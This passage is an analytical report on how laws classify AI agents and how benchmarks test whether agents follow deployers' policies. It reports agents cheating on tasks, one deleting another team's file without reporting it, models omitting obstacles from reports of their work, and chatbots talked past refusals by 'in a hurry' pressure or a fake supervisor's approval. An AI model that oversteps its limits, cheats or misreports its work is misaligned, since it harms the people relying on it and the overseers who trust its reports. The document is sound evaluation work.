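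Describing the software as scripted helps the deployer much more if the same software makes a decision listed in Annex III of the AI Act. The list includes decisions to grant or deny essential public assistance, such as whether a public authority refunds part of a poor household's heating costs. A generative agent or a trained classifier that made these decisions would be high-risk. A program that used only human-written rules could reject the same households for the same reasons without any duty under the AI Act, though data protection and administrative law would still apply.

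The more sweeping claim, that a system is not AI at all, also leaves less evidence. A provider who makes it has to file nothing under the Act, whereas one who says its AI only does a narrow procedural task must write an assessment and register the system. An authority can still investigate a system described as not AI, but no database entry will draw its attention.

A provider's marketing can count against it, however, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by the provider's "promotional or sales materials and statements". In the general part of its draft guidelines, the European Commission writes that a clause excluding high-risk uses is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote them. A vendor that sold its agent to benefits offices as an autonomous caseworker would struggle to convince an authority that the agent only sorts forms. An authority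 can penalize a provider if it finds that the provider misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk rules.

### Colorado's exclusion for chatbots

Colorado's broad 2024 AI law excluded chatbots that answered questions under an "accepted use policy" against discriminatory or harmful content, as long as they were not a substantial factor in an important decision about someone. That law never took effect. On May 14, 2026, the governor signed a replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, whose duties begin on January 1, 2027.

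The exclusion for chatbots survived, with different conditions. The new law covers technology that materially influences a "consequential decision", meaning one about a person's access to education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services. A chatbot that provides information, answers questions or generates other content is outside the law if it meets both of these conditions:

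- Nobody has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended it for use in a consequential decision.
- An acceptable use policy prohibits using its content in such a decision.

This exclusion comes about as close as a law does to making a duty depend on a description, because companies write their own advertising, contracts and policies. But "configured" refers to what the company has built, so a health insurer that sets up a chatbot to approve or refuse claims cannot rely on the exclusion by advertising the bot as an information service. A bot that only tells customers what a human has decided probably falls outside the law anyway, because the law separately excludes the "communication of decisions", along with customer service triage and some narrow procedural tasks.

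Calling its chatbot scripted would not help the insurer avoid Colorado's law. The law's definition covers technology that processes personal data and "uses computation" to produce output for a decision about an individual, whether or not the technology infers or learns anything. The law exempts some simple tools by name, such as calculators and databases, but it would probably cover a fixed decision tree that refused insurance claims. The same decision tree would probably not count as an AI system under EU law.

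Colorado's law doesn't cover the shop's refund agent under either description, because a refund for a kettle falls in none of the seven areas.

General-purpose assistants are harder to classify. Suppose a landlord asks one which of two applicants to accept, although the developer's policy forbids this. The exclusion applies only if no "person" intends the technology for such a decision, and the landlord is a person. On that reading, the landlord could not rely on the developer's policy to qualify for the exclusion. The policy would still help the developer, which has to give deployers documentation only for uses it marketed, configured or contracted for.

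ZwillGen's *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that most general-purpose chatbots will fall outside the law if companies configure and govern them properly. It advises a developer to "make clear in its marketing and contracts" that a general-purpose system is not for consequential decisions. This advice is legitimate, and a developer that follows it honestly may discourage bad uses, but it also shows how easily a company can meet the written part of the test.

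The law will require developers of the systems it covers to notify deployers of any update likely to materially affect a system's output in ways relevant to its intended use. NEDA lacked this protection, but the law would probably not have covered Tessa, because Tessa gave information and did not decide who received care.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Companies normally get 60 days to correct a violation first, if it can be corrected. The privacy group EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many likely users of such technology are exempt and that individuals cannot sue. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) filed draft rules on August 11, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for October 26. The draft rules also cover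 a separate state law on chatbot safety, so a chatbot that falls outside the law on decisions may still be subject to that one.

### California's companion chatbots

California decides which chatbots to regulate by what people use them for. Senate Bill 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, which are AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled. They must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and meet further duties towards children.

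As enacted, the law excludes bots used only for customer service, a business's internal operations or technical assistance. The exclusion would cover both versions of the refund agent. It would also cover a generative agent that chatted warmly with customers, if the company used it only for customer service. Olive, for example, would not have counted as a companion just because it talked about its mother.

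The word "only" limits how much a company can gain by labeling its agent a service tool. If a bank's service agent also offered nightly conversations to lonely customers, the bank could no longer say it used the agent only for service. It is harder to classify an agent that drifts into that role because customers treat it as a friend. The company may not have intended this use, but its transcripts would show it.

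The deployer of a scripted support chatbot that is not for customer service could argue instead that the chatbot's responses are not "adaptive". This argument would have been plausible for the original Tessa, which had only a few stored replies for each question, but much weaker after Cass added generated answers.

### How the FDA separates health software

For health software in the United States, the purpose that the maker claims matters most. The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. Its approach to software produces three broad groups:

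- **Not a device.** Under a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, this group includes software for a clinic's administration and software that encourages a healthy lifestyle without reference to a disease. It also includes some tools that advise health professionals, if the professional can independently review the basis for the advice.
- **Low risk.** Some functions may meet the definition of a device, but the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for them. One of its examples is an app that offers people with diagnosed anxiety or depression a coping "skill of the day".
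- **Regulated devices.** The remaining functions face the ordinary rules for devices, which for a new kind of treatment usually means FDA review before sale.

None of these groups is reserved for scripted software. In 2024 the FDA cleared Rejoyn, a prescription app of exercises and lessons. Its content was fixed in advance, but its maker claimed that it treated depression. A generative chatbot offered only for general wellbeing may need no review, even though nobody can list in advance what it will say. Before Tessa's upgrade, regulators could have asked whether it was a medical device, because its purpose was to prevent eating disorders.

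The FDA has, however, considered generative systems separately. On November 6, 2025, its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met to discuss generative AI in mental-health devices. The FDA had not yet authorised any such device. It asked the panel to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot that provides therapy to adults with depression, and then how the risks would change if, for instance, it were available without a prescription. The committee can only advise, so the meeting did not create a new legal category.

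This approach gives companies a reason to choose their words carefully. "Helps you manage stress" and "treats anxiety" can describe the same conversation, but only the second plainly makes the software a device. The same applies to "administrative" and "clinical". As in Utah, the company's choice of words may be a poor guide to how much judgment the system exercises.

### Self-classification

It makes sense to regulate simple software more lightly because staff can read every stored reply and follow each branch of a decision tree, and a test of the tree remains valid until someone edits it. Requiring a risk assessment for every web form and spreadsheet would cost a great deal and uncover little. The European Parliament and Council gave similar reasons for the 2026 amendments, noting that most companies in the EU are small and that the burden of compliance was heavier than expected.

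But simple software can do great harm when it makes important decisions. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ended in 2020, the government calculated welfare debts by averaging people's yearly income over two-week periods. A spreadsheet could do this calculation, but the results were wrong for anyone with irregular work, and the government unlawfully demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people. A similar calculation in Europe would probably fall outside the AI Act, whereas Colorado's broader definition could cover it. Colorado's approach seems better on this point, because a household refused a benefit loses the same amount whether a person or a model wrote the rule.

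A separate objection is that companies classify their own systems. They know far more about those systems than an authority does, and they save money if they choose the lighter category. Authorities could instead approve each classification in advance, but that is hardly practical for every chatbot on the market. The EU has a reasonable compromise for Annex III systems, which lets the provider decide but requires it to leave a record. The main gap is that a provider who denies that its system is AI leaves no record.

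Self-classification can also fail without any dishonesty. NEDA appears to have believed its own description of Tessa as rule-based. If a legal duty had depended on that description, NEDA would have misclassified Tessa in good faith, and its users would have been as exposed as if the error were deliberate. A duty to recheck the classification after every update might have helped them, even though a penalty for deliberate evasion would not have.

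The evidence so far doesn't show that any of the deployers discussed called a generative system scripted to avoid a legal duty. Doctronic came closest when it argued for lighter scrutiny of routine refills, but it did so openly, to a regulator that could read the rest of the proposal and reject it. The laws and ZwillGen's advice show that companies have an incentive to choose their descriptions with the rules in mind, but not that companies misdescribe their systems to avoid those rules.

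It is also early to expect such evidence. Colorado's duties start in January 2027 and the EU's duties for Annex III systems in December 2027, so deployers have had little to gain from avoiding them. Once the EU's rules apply, an authority will be able to ask a vendor for its written assessment and compare it with the vendor's sales pages.

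## What tests of rule-following have found

A vendor that describes its agent's limits, on a sales page or in a written assessment, should know how often the agent follows them. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks. In 2026 several teams used benchmarks to compare agents whose rules appear only in the prompt with agents that have some enforcement outside the model. Outside enforcement usually helped, and in one domain it more than tripled the share of tasks an agent completed reliably. Even the best agents still failed many tasks.

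### How τ-bench and τ²-bench work

Much of this research uses τ-bench, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024, or its successor τ²-bench, which Barres and colleagues introduced in 2025. τ²-bench covers an airline (50 tasks), a shop (114) and a telecoms company (114). Each of the three has:

- a written policy, which goes into the agent's system prompt
- a database of customers, bookings or orders
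- tools, some of which only look things up while others change the database
- a simulated customer, played by a second LLM from a script that the agent cannot see

Suppose the script has a simulated customer ask to remove one passenger from a booking, which the airline's policy forbids. The customer may argue when the agent refuses. After the conversation, software compares the database with what it should contain if the agent handled the request correctly. The booking should be unchanged, so an agent that gave in fails. Other tasks require a change, such as cancelling a ticket the customer bought less than 24 hours ago, and an agent fails those if it refuses. Some tasks also require certain plain-English statements about the conversation to be true.

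The telecoms tasks are harder to control because the agent has to talk the customer through some steps on the customer's own phone and then find out whether they worked.

### Succeeding every time

An agent that handles a request correctly once may get it wrong the next time, because the model's output varies. The benchmarks therefore report pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at the same task. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that it handles the same request correctly for eight customers in a row is 0.9^8, or about 43%.

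Researchers estimate pass^k from a limited number of attempts at each task. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes. This equals C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. With three successes in four attempts, pass^1 is 3/4, pass^2 is 3/6 and pass^4 is zero. The benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over all tasks.

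When Yao and colleagues introduced τ-bench, GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, succeeded at fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 in the shop was below 25%. Those scores are now history. Kang and colleagues, who built the PolicyGuard verifier, and a later paper by the same three researchers give more recent ones for agents with the policy only in the prompt:

| Model | Domain | pass^1 | pass^4 |
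|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | Airline | 64.0% | 46.0% |
| GPT 5.4 | Shop | 80.0% | 59.6% |
| GPT 5.4 | Telecoms | 38.4% | 19.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Airline | 81.5% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Airline | 70.0% | 48.0% |

OpenAI released GPT 5.4 in March 2026, and all three developers have released stronger models since, so the best agents today probably score higher. But a deployer may well be running an older or cheaper model.

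If GPT 5.4 had a 64% chance of success at every airline task, its pass^4 would be about 17%. It was 46% because the agent succeeded every time at some tasks and failed every time at others. A deployer can discover a consistent failure with a single test. Erratic failures are harder to find, because the agent may pass a test by luck.

### JourneyBench: letting code choose the next step

Balaji and colleagues built a hybrid agent in which code selects the next step. It beat a purely prompted agent on JourneyBench, their own benchmark of 703 simulated conversations about online shopping, loan applications and telecoms. An LLM drafted ten business procedures for the benchmark, and five contact-centre workers reviewed them. All five approved four of the drafts, and the researchers used three.

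A conversation scores zero if the agent leaves out a tool call, adds one or makes the calls in the wrong order. Otherwise the score is the share of details, such as the applicant's credit score, that the agent filled in correctly. GPT-4o averaged 0.564 with the whole procedure in one prompt and 0.717 in the hybrid. The smaller GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.437 to 0.649, so it did better in the hybrid than the larger model did with a prompt alone.

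The average hides where the improvement came from. These are GPT-4o's scores in three kinds of conversation:

| Situation | Single prompt | Code selects the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 |
| The customer does not supply a necessary detail | 0.309 | 0.530 |

The two designs performed equally well when nothing went wrong, but one handled tool failures far better. A buyer who watched a smooth demonstration of each would not see this difference. Both designs still had trouble with missing details. Some of the low scores resulted from the simulated customer occasionally inventing a detail or ending the conversation too early.

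Other companies may not see a gain of the same size. The models date from 2024, and the procedures were already graphs, which suits an agent that follows a graph. Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that their design depends on modelling the business logic precisely. A company whose refund policy is four pages of prose with exceptions would first have to turn it into steps. The researchers also did not report separately how often the hybrid stopped a customer who should have been allowed to continue.

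### PolicyGuard: a verifier before each change

PolicyGuard lets the agent run the conversation without the company controlling every step. Whenever the agent tries to change the database, a verifier reads the whole dialogue. Kang and colleagues tested it on the airline tasks with three models, running each task four times and using the same model as agent and verifier. They compared it with ToolGuard, whose Python checks have no access to the conversation.

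The airline's policy requires the agent to refuse in 24 of the 50 tasks. With the policy only in the prompt, GPT 5.4 and Gemini each refused correctly in all four attempts on 18 of these tasks, and Claude did so on 23. With PolicyGuard, all three models did so on all 24. Overall pass^4 rose by 12 percentage points for GPT 5.4 and Gemini and by 6 for Claude.

Almost all of the improvement came from better refusals. In the other 26 tasks the customer was entitled to a change, and here the two kinds of guard differed greatly:

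| Model | Attempted changes that ToolGuard blocked | Attempted changes that PolicyGuard blocked | Reliable tasks, prompt only | Reliable tasks, ToolGuard | Reliable tasks, PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 74% | 41% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 36% | 13 | 5 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% | 55% | 6 | 3 | 6 |

("Reliable" means that the agent completed the task in all four attempts, out of 26 tasks.)

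These blocks are not necessarily mistakes. An agent that tries to book a flight before the customer has confirmed the details should be stopped, and it can then ask for confirmation and try again. PolicyGuard tells the agent what is missing, and the agent could usually correct the problem in one turn. ToolGuard returns a fixed error message, after which agents tended to retry blindly. With Claude, the number of legitimate customer requests that the agent handled reliably fell from 13 to 5.

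Some of PolicyGuard's blocks were also plainly wrong. In one conversation, the customer wrote, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead." The Gemini verifier blocked the change because the reply was not the literal word "yes". In another, it required a formal offer of travel insurance, which the customer had already declined. The agent succeeded at both tasks on every attempt without a verifier, but with the verifier it succeeded at the first on only one of four attempts and at the second on two of four.

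The verifier also let through two changes that it should have blocked. It accepted the agent's false claims that a gift card would cover a fare difference and that a certain flight existed. The airline's simulated booking software rejected both requests, so neither change was made. This is a good reason to keep ordinary code checks behind a verifier.

Much of the verifier's value came from reading the conversation. When the researchers hid the dialogue from a simpler version of PolicyGuard, it let the agent complete none of 104 attempts at the tasks that required a change. Using a separate verifier also helped. When GPT 5.4 reviewed its own proposed changes against the same policy and checklist, pass^4 rose from 46% to 50%, compared with 58% for PolicyGuard.

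PolicyGuard was fairly robust to deception. In one test, the simulated customers insisted that a supervisor named Mark had already approved their request by phone. GPT 5.4 then reliably refused in 21 tasks, down from 24 but still more than the 18 it managed without the verifier.

The extra model calls cost about one cent per conversation with GPT 5.4 and added 13 seconds to an average of 32. With Gemini the delay was 45 seconds, which would be annoying in a chat window and probably unacceptable on the phone.

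The verifier relied partly on a checklist that an LLM had written from the airline's policy. The researchers compared the two by hand and found that the checklist stated 34 of the 43 requirements exactly, eight partially and one not at all. It also listed three free bags instead of four for some passengers. The verifier could still read the original policy, but a company that turned such a checklist into code and discarded the original would enforce the wrong baggage rule every time.

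### PolicyGuide: help with the whole procedure

Outside the airline, PolicyGuard raised GPT 5.4's pass^4 by only about one percentage point, both in the shop and at the telecoms company. A follow-up paper, *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), offers an explanation. More than half of the requirements in the telecoms policy are about the order of steps, compared with less than 5% in the other two policies. An agent can skip a diagnosis or give the customer the wrong instruction without trying to change the database, so a verifier that runs only when the agent attempts a change will miss these errors.

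PolicyGuide therefore intervenes earlier. An LLM first converts the policy into a graph of steps. Each time the customer writes, a verifier determines how far each request has progressed and gives the agent the next requirement to handle. Ordinary code stores the position in the graph, so the system does not rely on the model to keep track of it.

This raised GPT 5.4's pass^4 at the telecoms company from 19.3% to 61.4%. The airline score rose from 46% to 62%, while the shop's rose by less than two points, which could be chance. The gain was largest where the order of steps matters most, which fits the explanation.

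To test whether the agent could follow the graph on its own, the researchers also put the same graph in its prompt and removed the verifier and the stored position. On a 40-task subset for the telecoms company, pass^4 rose from 25% to 32.5%, compared with 67.5% for the full system. On a similar subset for the shop, it fell from 57.5% to 35%. This is some of the clearest evidence that it matters whether a rule is in the prompt or in the system around the agent, because the agent had the same instructions in both cases. The result suggests that a deployer whose agent skips steps could make things worse by writing a longer, more precise prompt.

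PolicyGuide was a little less strict than PolicyGuard. On the airline tasks, GPT 5.4 reliably completed nine of the 26 legitimate changes with PolicyGuide, compared with five with PolicyGuard, but it reliably refused in only 22 of the 24 forbidden cases, compared with all 24. Which is better depends on the business. An airline may accept a few improper changes in return for more satisfied customers, but a pharmacy should not.

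Agents also sometimes reached the correct result without following the procedure. Two of the researchers drew up the required order of steps for the 40 telecoms tasks and checked all 160 runs. With PolicyGuide, 56.2% of runs had both the right result and every required step, compared with 17.5% for the prompted agent and 13.1% for PolicyGuard. In an audit of 18 failed runs, ten were due to the verifier handing the customer to a human too early, and eight to the agent not handing the customer over when it should have.

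PolicyGuide's code removes the first change that the current step does not allow, but then stops checking until the customer writes again. An agent that immediately repeated the request would get it through. The researchers therefore describe the system as advisory. A vendor could truthfully say that code blocks unauthorised changes, and a customer would reasonably but wrongly conclude that such changes are impossible.

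The guidance costs about $0.40 per conversation. That is cheap compared with a human agent's time, though far more than PolicyGuard.

### CXBench: the right result without the legal step

In regulated sectors, a skipped step can break the law even if the customer gets what they asked for. Suppose a customer phones a bank about a payment they did not authorise. Regulation E, a US rule on electronic transfers, requires a bank that wants written confirmation to say so during the call and give the address to send it to. Two agents could file identical disputes even if only one gave this notice. A benchmark that checks only the final database would pass both.

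*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens. It has 120 tasks in banking, telecoms, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits, each linked to requirements from US regulations. Seven models each attempted every task once, for a total of 840 runs. Software checked the result and some of the steps, such as whether the customer had confirmed the details before the agent filed a request. An LLM judge read the conversation to check requirements that depend on wording, such as a ban on misleading promises.

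The agents achieved the right result in 69.3% of runs, but only 13.8% of runs both achieved it and followed the required process. About four out of five apparent successes had therefore skipped or broken at least one requirement. In banking, 94.3% of runs ended with the right result, but only 5.7% did so while following the required process.

The ranking of the models also changed. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both got the right result in 77.5% of runs, but GLM-5.1 passed both checks in 21.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 13.3%. GPT-5.4 got the right result less often (64.2%) but passed both checks in 20.8% of runs, more often than DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A bank that chose a model by how often it completed requests could pick one that omits more legal notices.

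The 13.8% does not measure the share of conversations that would satisfy a regulator, because a run fails if the agent misses even one minor requirement. The requirements are also the researchers' interpretation of the regulations, and the experts who reviewed them were software engineers. Most of the failures depend on the LLM judge, which was the only check to reject 329 of the 466 runs with a correct result but a faulty process.

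The judge does not seem to have been too harsh, however. Yu and colleagues compared its verdicts with a human reviewer's on 120 conversations, and the two agreed on 88.3%. The published rates imply that the judge passed 33 conversations and the reviewer only 27. The researchers had used the same conversations to refine the judge, so it may agree with people less often on new ones.

CXBench also tested code enforcement. Normally, the agent could only draft a request, and software filed it after the customer had confirmed the details. When the researchers let GPT-5.4 file requests itself, the share of runs that passed both checks fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. Most of this drop came from the scoring, because some of the checks were about who filed the request. Without those checks, the rate was 18.3%, and the remaining difference could easily be chance. Controlling the filing in code guarantees that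 the customer confirms first, but it does little to make the agent give a legal notice, which needs its own check.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

Benchmarks can be faulty too. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (August 2026), Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen examined the airline tasks of τ³-bench, which corrects flawed tasks from earlier versions of the benchmark. They asked two LLM judges which of the airline's policy rules each customer's request would break.

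The judges found only 0.38 to 0.60 such conflicts per task, while tasks that the strongest models had generated for another benchmark contained 1.5 to 2.3. The researchers counted a rule as covered if at least three tasks challenged it, and the 50 tasks covered only 31% of the rules according to one judge and 46% according to the other.

Koren and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the rules are not challenged by any task. Their figures do not quite establish this, because a rule also counts as uncovered if only one or two tasks challenge it. The gap between 31% and 46% suggests that the judges' verdicts are uncertain too. Still, it is fair to conclude that the benchmark tests many rules lightly or not at all.

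PolicyGuard's perfect record on 24 forbidden requests is evidence only about the rules those requests would break. An agent could ignore a rule completely and keep its score if no customer in the benchmark asks for something that breaks it. A vendor that quotes a high τ²-bench score to a bank has shown even less about whether the agent will follow the bank's own policy, because the benchmark does not contain that policy.

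Flawed tasks can also lower a good agent's score. Koren and colleagues cite earlier work that found ambiguous and incorrect tasks in τ-bench, and an agent may fail such a task by following the policy correctly. These flaws affect comparisons less than absolute scores, because all the designs face the same tasks. The 12-point improvement from PolicyGuard is therefore better evidence than the 58% GPT 5.4 reached with it.

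Another apparent problem in the critique is probably less serious. The judges gave τ³-bench low marks for how well the behaviour its tasks expect from the agent matches the policy. But τ³-bench usually records only the correct outcome, such as whether the agent should approve a cancellation, and the judges deducted points for every step that the task did not mention. The low marks do not show that the expected outcomes are wrong.

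### Why a new model can change the claim

Public benchmark tasks can end up in a model's training data, which may raise its score without making it more reliable. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, keeps its tasks private for this reason. In December 2026 it launched the public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in which an agent can cheat by tampering with the scoring, defeating the purpose of the task or crossing a boundary. One agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

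The 20 models cheated at very different rates. According to Gray Swan, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

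Gray Swan chose situations that tempt an agent to cheat, and routine customer questions rarely do, so these rates do not predict how often a refund agent will break its rules. But the differences between models matter to a deployer, because a vendor can replace the model behind an agent without changing anything else. A company that moved its agent from Gemini 4 Neon to Gemini 3.8 Flash could keep the same prompt, documents and product name, but by Gray Swan's measure the new model would be almost eight times as likely to take a forbidden shortcut.

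An instruction not to cheat may help, but its effect also depends on the model. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested such instructions on 22 models in cybersecurity tasks. The strictest version reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, but cheating rose in four of the models.

The enforcement around a model may also need retesting when the model or the verifier changes. ToolGuard raised GPT 5.4's pass^4 on the airline tasks by 6 percentage points but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14. When Kang and colleagues kept GPT 5.4 as the agent but switched the PolicyGuard verifier to the cheaper GPT 5.4-mini, pass^4 fell from 58% to 52%.

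If the refund tool itself checks a 30-day limit, that limit holds whichever model sends the request. So a deployer that changes models can still say its agent cannot pay a late refund through that tool. But the deployer needs new tests before it repeats a claim about what the agent tells customers.

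## How to check whether a claimed constraint holds

Regulators, business customers and journalists may also want to test whether an agent keeps to the limits its deployer describes. They can follow much the same procedure as the deployer, although they usually cannot see the code. The early steps deserve care because they determine how much testing the later ones require.

### Turn the claim into a testable sentence

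Nobody can test the claim that an agent "works within strict parameters", because no conversation would clearly contradict it. The tester first has to replace it with sentences about events that should not happen. For the shop that gives no refunds after 30 days, they could be:

1. The agent never pays out money, a voucher or store credit for an order more than 30 days old.
2. The agent never tells a customer that the shop will refund such an order.
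3. The agent never refuses a refund because of the time limit when the order is 30 days old or less.

The first two are separate because a check in the refund tool can guarantee the first but not the second. The third is included because an agent that refused everyone would pass the other two.

The sentences don't specify whether the 30 days run from purchase or delivery, whether faulty goods are an exception, or whether "I'm sure we can sort something out" counts as a promise. The shop should decide these points before the test, since afterwards everyone will be tempted to excuse the borderline cases. To check the wording, two people can separately label the same few dozen conversations. If they often disagree about what counts as a violation, the sentence is too vague.

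A deployer who will not accept any such sentence is probably not promising anything.

### Find out where the rule is enforced

Next, the tester asks the deployer to point to the rule and show it. What to ask for depends on the answer.

| Where the rule is | What to ask for | What tests still have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Stored replies | The full list of replies, and confirmation that nothing else can write to the customer | Whether the program picks the right reply |
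| System prompt | The whole prompt as the model receives it, with the model's name and version | How often the model breaks the rule |
| Retrieved documents | The collection, its last update, and the passages fetched for some sample questions | Whether the replies match the passages |
| Verifier | Its instructions, what triggers it and a record of what it has blocked | What it misses, and what it blocks wrongly |
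| Code in a tool | The code, the source of its data and every other route to the same action | Whether the live tool runs this code |
| Human approval | What the reviewer sees, the time spent per case and how often reviewers refuse | Whether reviewers catch errors planted in the queue |

If an inspector has read the refund tool's code and found no other way to pay out money, a few tests around the limit are enough, such as on days 29, 30 and 31 and with an order placed just before midnight, because ordinary code applies the limit the same way every time. Reading a prompt is much less informative, because it shows which instructions the model was given but not how often it follows them. An outsider who can't see the code should assume that the rule is in a prompt.

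The deployer may have to pass these questions on to its vendor. NEDA, for example, would have needed Cass to tell it whether any part of Tessa could generate a sentence that nobody had written.

### Test the version that customers use

A vendor's demonstration or a staff copy of the agent may have a different prompt, model or set of documents from the live agent, so the tester should use the same website or phone line as customers. The tester should also record the date and, if possible, the model and prompt versions.

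Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of seven chatbots and search tools, presented in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three of these questions, and ChatGPT to one in ten.

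Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the researchers had done part of the work through its API, which developers use to build their own products. The nonprofit answered that it had checked Claude's API responses against its web responses and found them comparable, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

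Anthropic's objection is good in principle. The Claude app gives the model default instructions, which the company had recently updated to improve how the model handles requests for voting advice, and an API test could miss their effect. The nonprofit's comparison is the right kind of answer, though it was internal. Running the whole test on the public website would have avoided the argument.

A company that builds its own support agent on the API would learn little about that agent from good results in the consumer app, because its customers may not get the app's safeguards.

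### Ordinary, unusual and hostile users

Testers tend to write tidier questions than customers do. The election researchers took their prompts verbatim from Google's autocomplete suggestions. A deployer can do something similar with questions from its own logs.

Service can be very different for unusual users, such as people who make typing errors, leave out a detail, qualify for an exception or write in another language. The chatbots in the election study refused, failed or gave no answer on 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. This difference would not show in an average over all users.

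Hostile users trying to make the agent break the rule don't stop at the first refusal. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports on a test by the US broadcaster NPR in which reporters asked five chatbots to recommend candidates in New York races to invented voters. All five declined at first, so a tester who asked only once would have recorded five correct refusals. The reporters got past most of the refusals by saying the user was "in a hurry", and after two or three prompts all but Google's Gemini supplied lists of candidates to at least some of the invented voters.

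OpenAI objected that the test deliberately sought a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. This objection is fair if the claim being tested is about what most voters see, but not if the claim is that the chatbot does not recommend candidates. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, said such a rule "has to work every time".

Ordinary traffic contains very little hostile use, so the months without an incident that deployers often point to are weak evidence that a constraint holds. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, about one in 50,000 (0.002%) contained a request that violated the company's election policies. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has only a 2% chance of containing such a request. A reviewer would need about 150,000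 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and a single request would show only how the model handled that attempt.

An attacker, unlike an ordinary customer, may keep sending a manipulative message until it works. If the message works once in 200 attempts, a deployer may never notice it in normal use, but an attacker who sends it 500 times has a 92% chance of getting through at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. The tester should therefore report separate results for ordinary, unusual and hostile users. For hostile users, the tester should report how much effort a skilled person needed to break the rule, because the percentage of successful attacks depends mostly on which attacks the tester tried.

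### Repeat each question and check what the agent did

If an agent breaks a rule in 10% of attempts at a particular question, five attempts have only a 41% chance of revealing it. A 95% chance takes 29 attempts. That is too many to run for every question, so testers should save the long runs for questions where a wrong answer would be expensive or dangerous.

The tester then has to compare what the agent told the customer with the tool outputs and the current database records, because the agent may have promised a refund that never went out.

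The agent's own report of its work cannot replace this comparison, even with the newest models. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work (quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz's 2026 commentary on the two models' safety report).

Records kept by someone else are better still. In Utah, pharmacists can see which renewals came from Doctronic's AI and refer any of them to a Doctronic physician, according to Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company. A count of those referrals would give the state evidence that doesn't depend on the AI or the physicians who review its decisions.

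### Retest after every change

A test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. A new model, an edited prompt, new documents or an update to the vendor's platform can each make it out of date, as Tessa's upgrade did. Results from before and after such a change should not be added together. If an agent passes 250 tests before a model change and 250 after it, only the second 250 count for the current version.

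The amount of retesting can depend on the change. When the shop edits its page on holiday returns, it can rerun the questions about returns and a sample of the rest. When the vendor replaces the model, the shop should rerun everything except perhaps the tests of code that no model can influence. Some vendors update models without announcing it, so running a small set of questions automatically every day can help the shop notice a change.

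The tester should also keep some questions secret. If the developers know all of them, they will adjust the prompt until the agent passes, and the test will then measure how well they did that.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose that an agent breaks a rule with probability *p* in each test and that the tests are independent. The chance of seeing no violations in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. As *p* rises, a clean result becomes less and less likely. The value at which its chance falls to 5% is the upper 95% confidence limit:

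*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the shortcut for *n* above 30, so that surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication would not conclude that it never happens.

| Tests without a violation | Upper 95% limit | Shortcut (3/*n*) |
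|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
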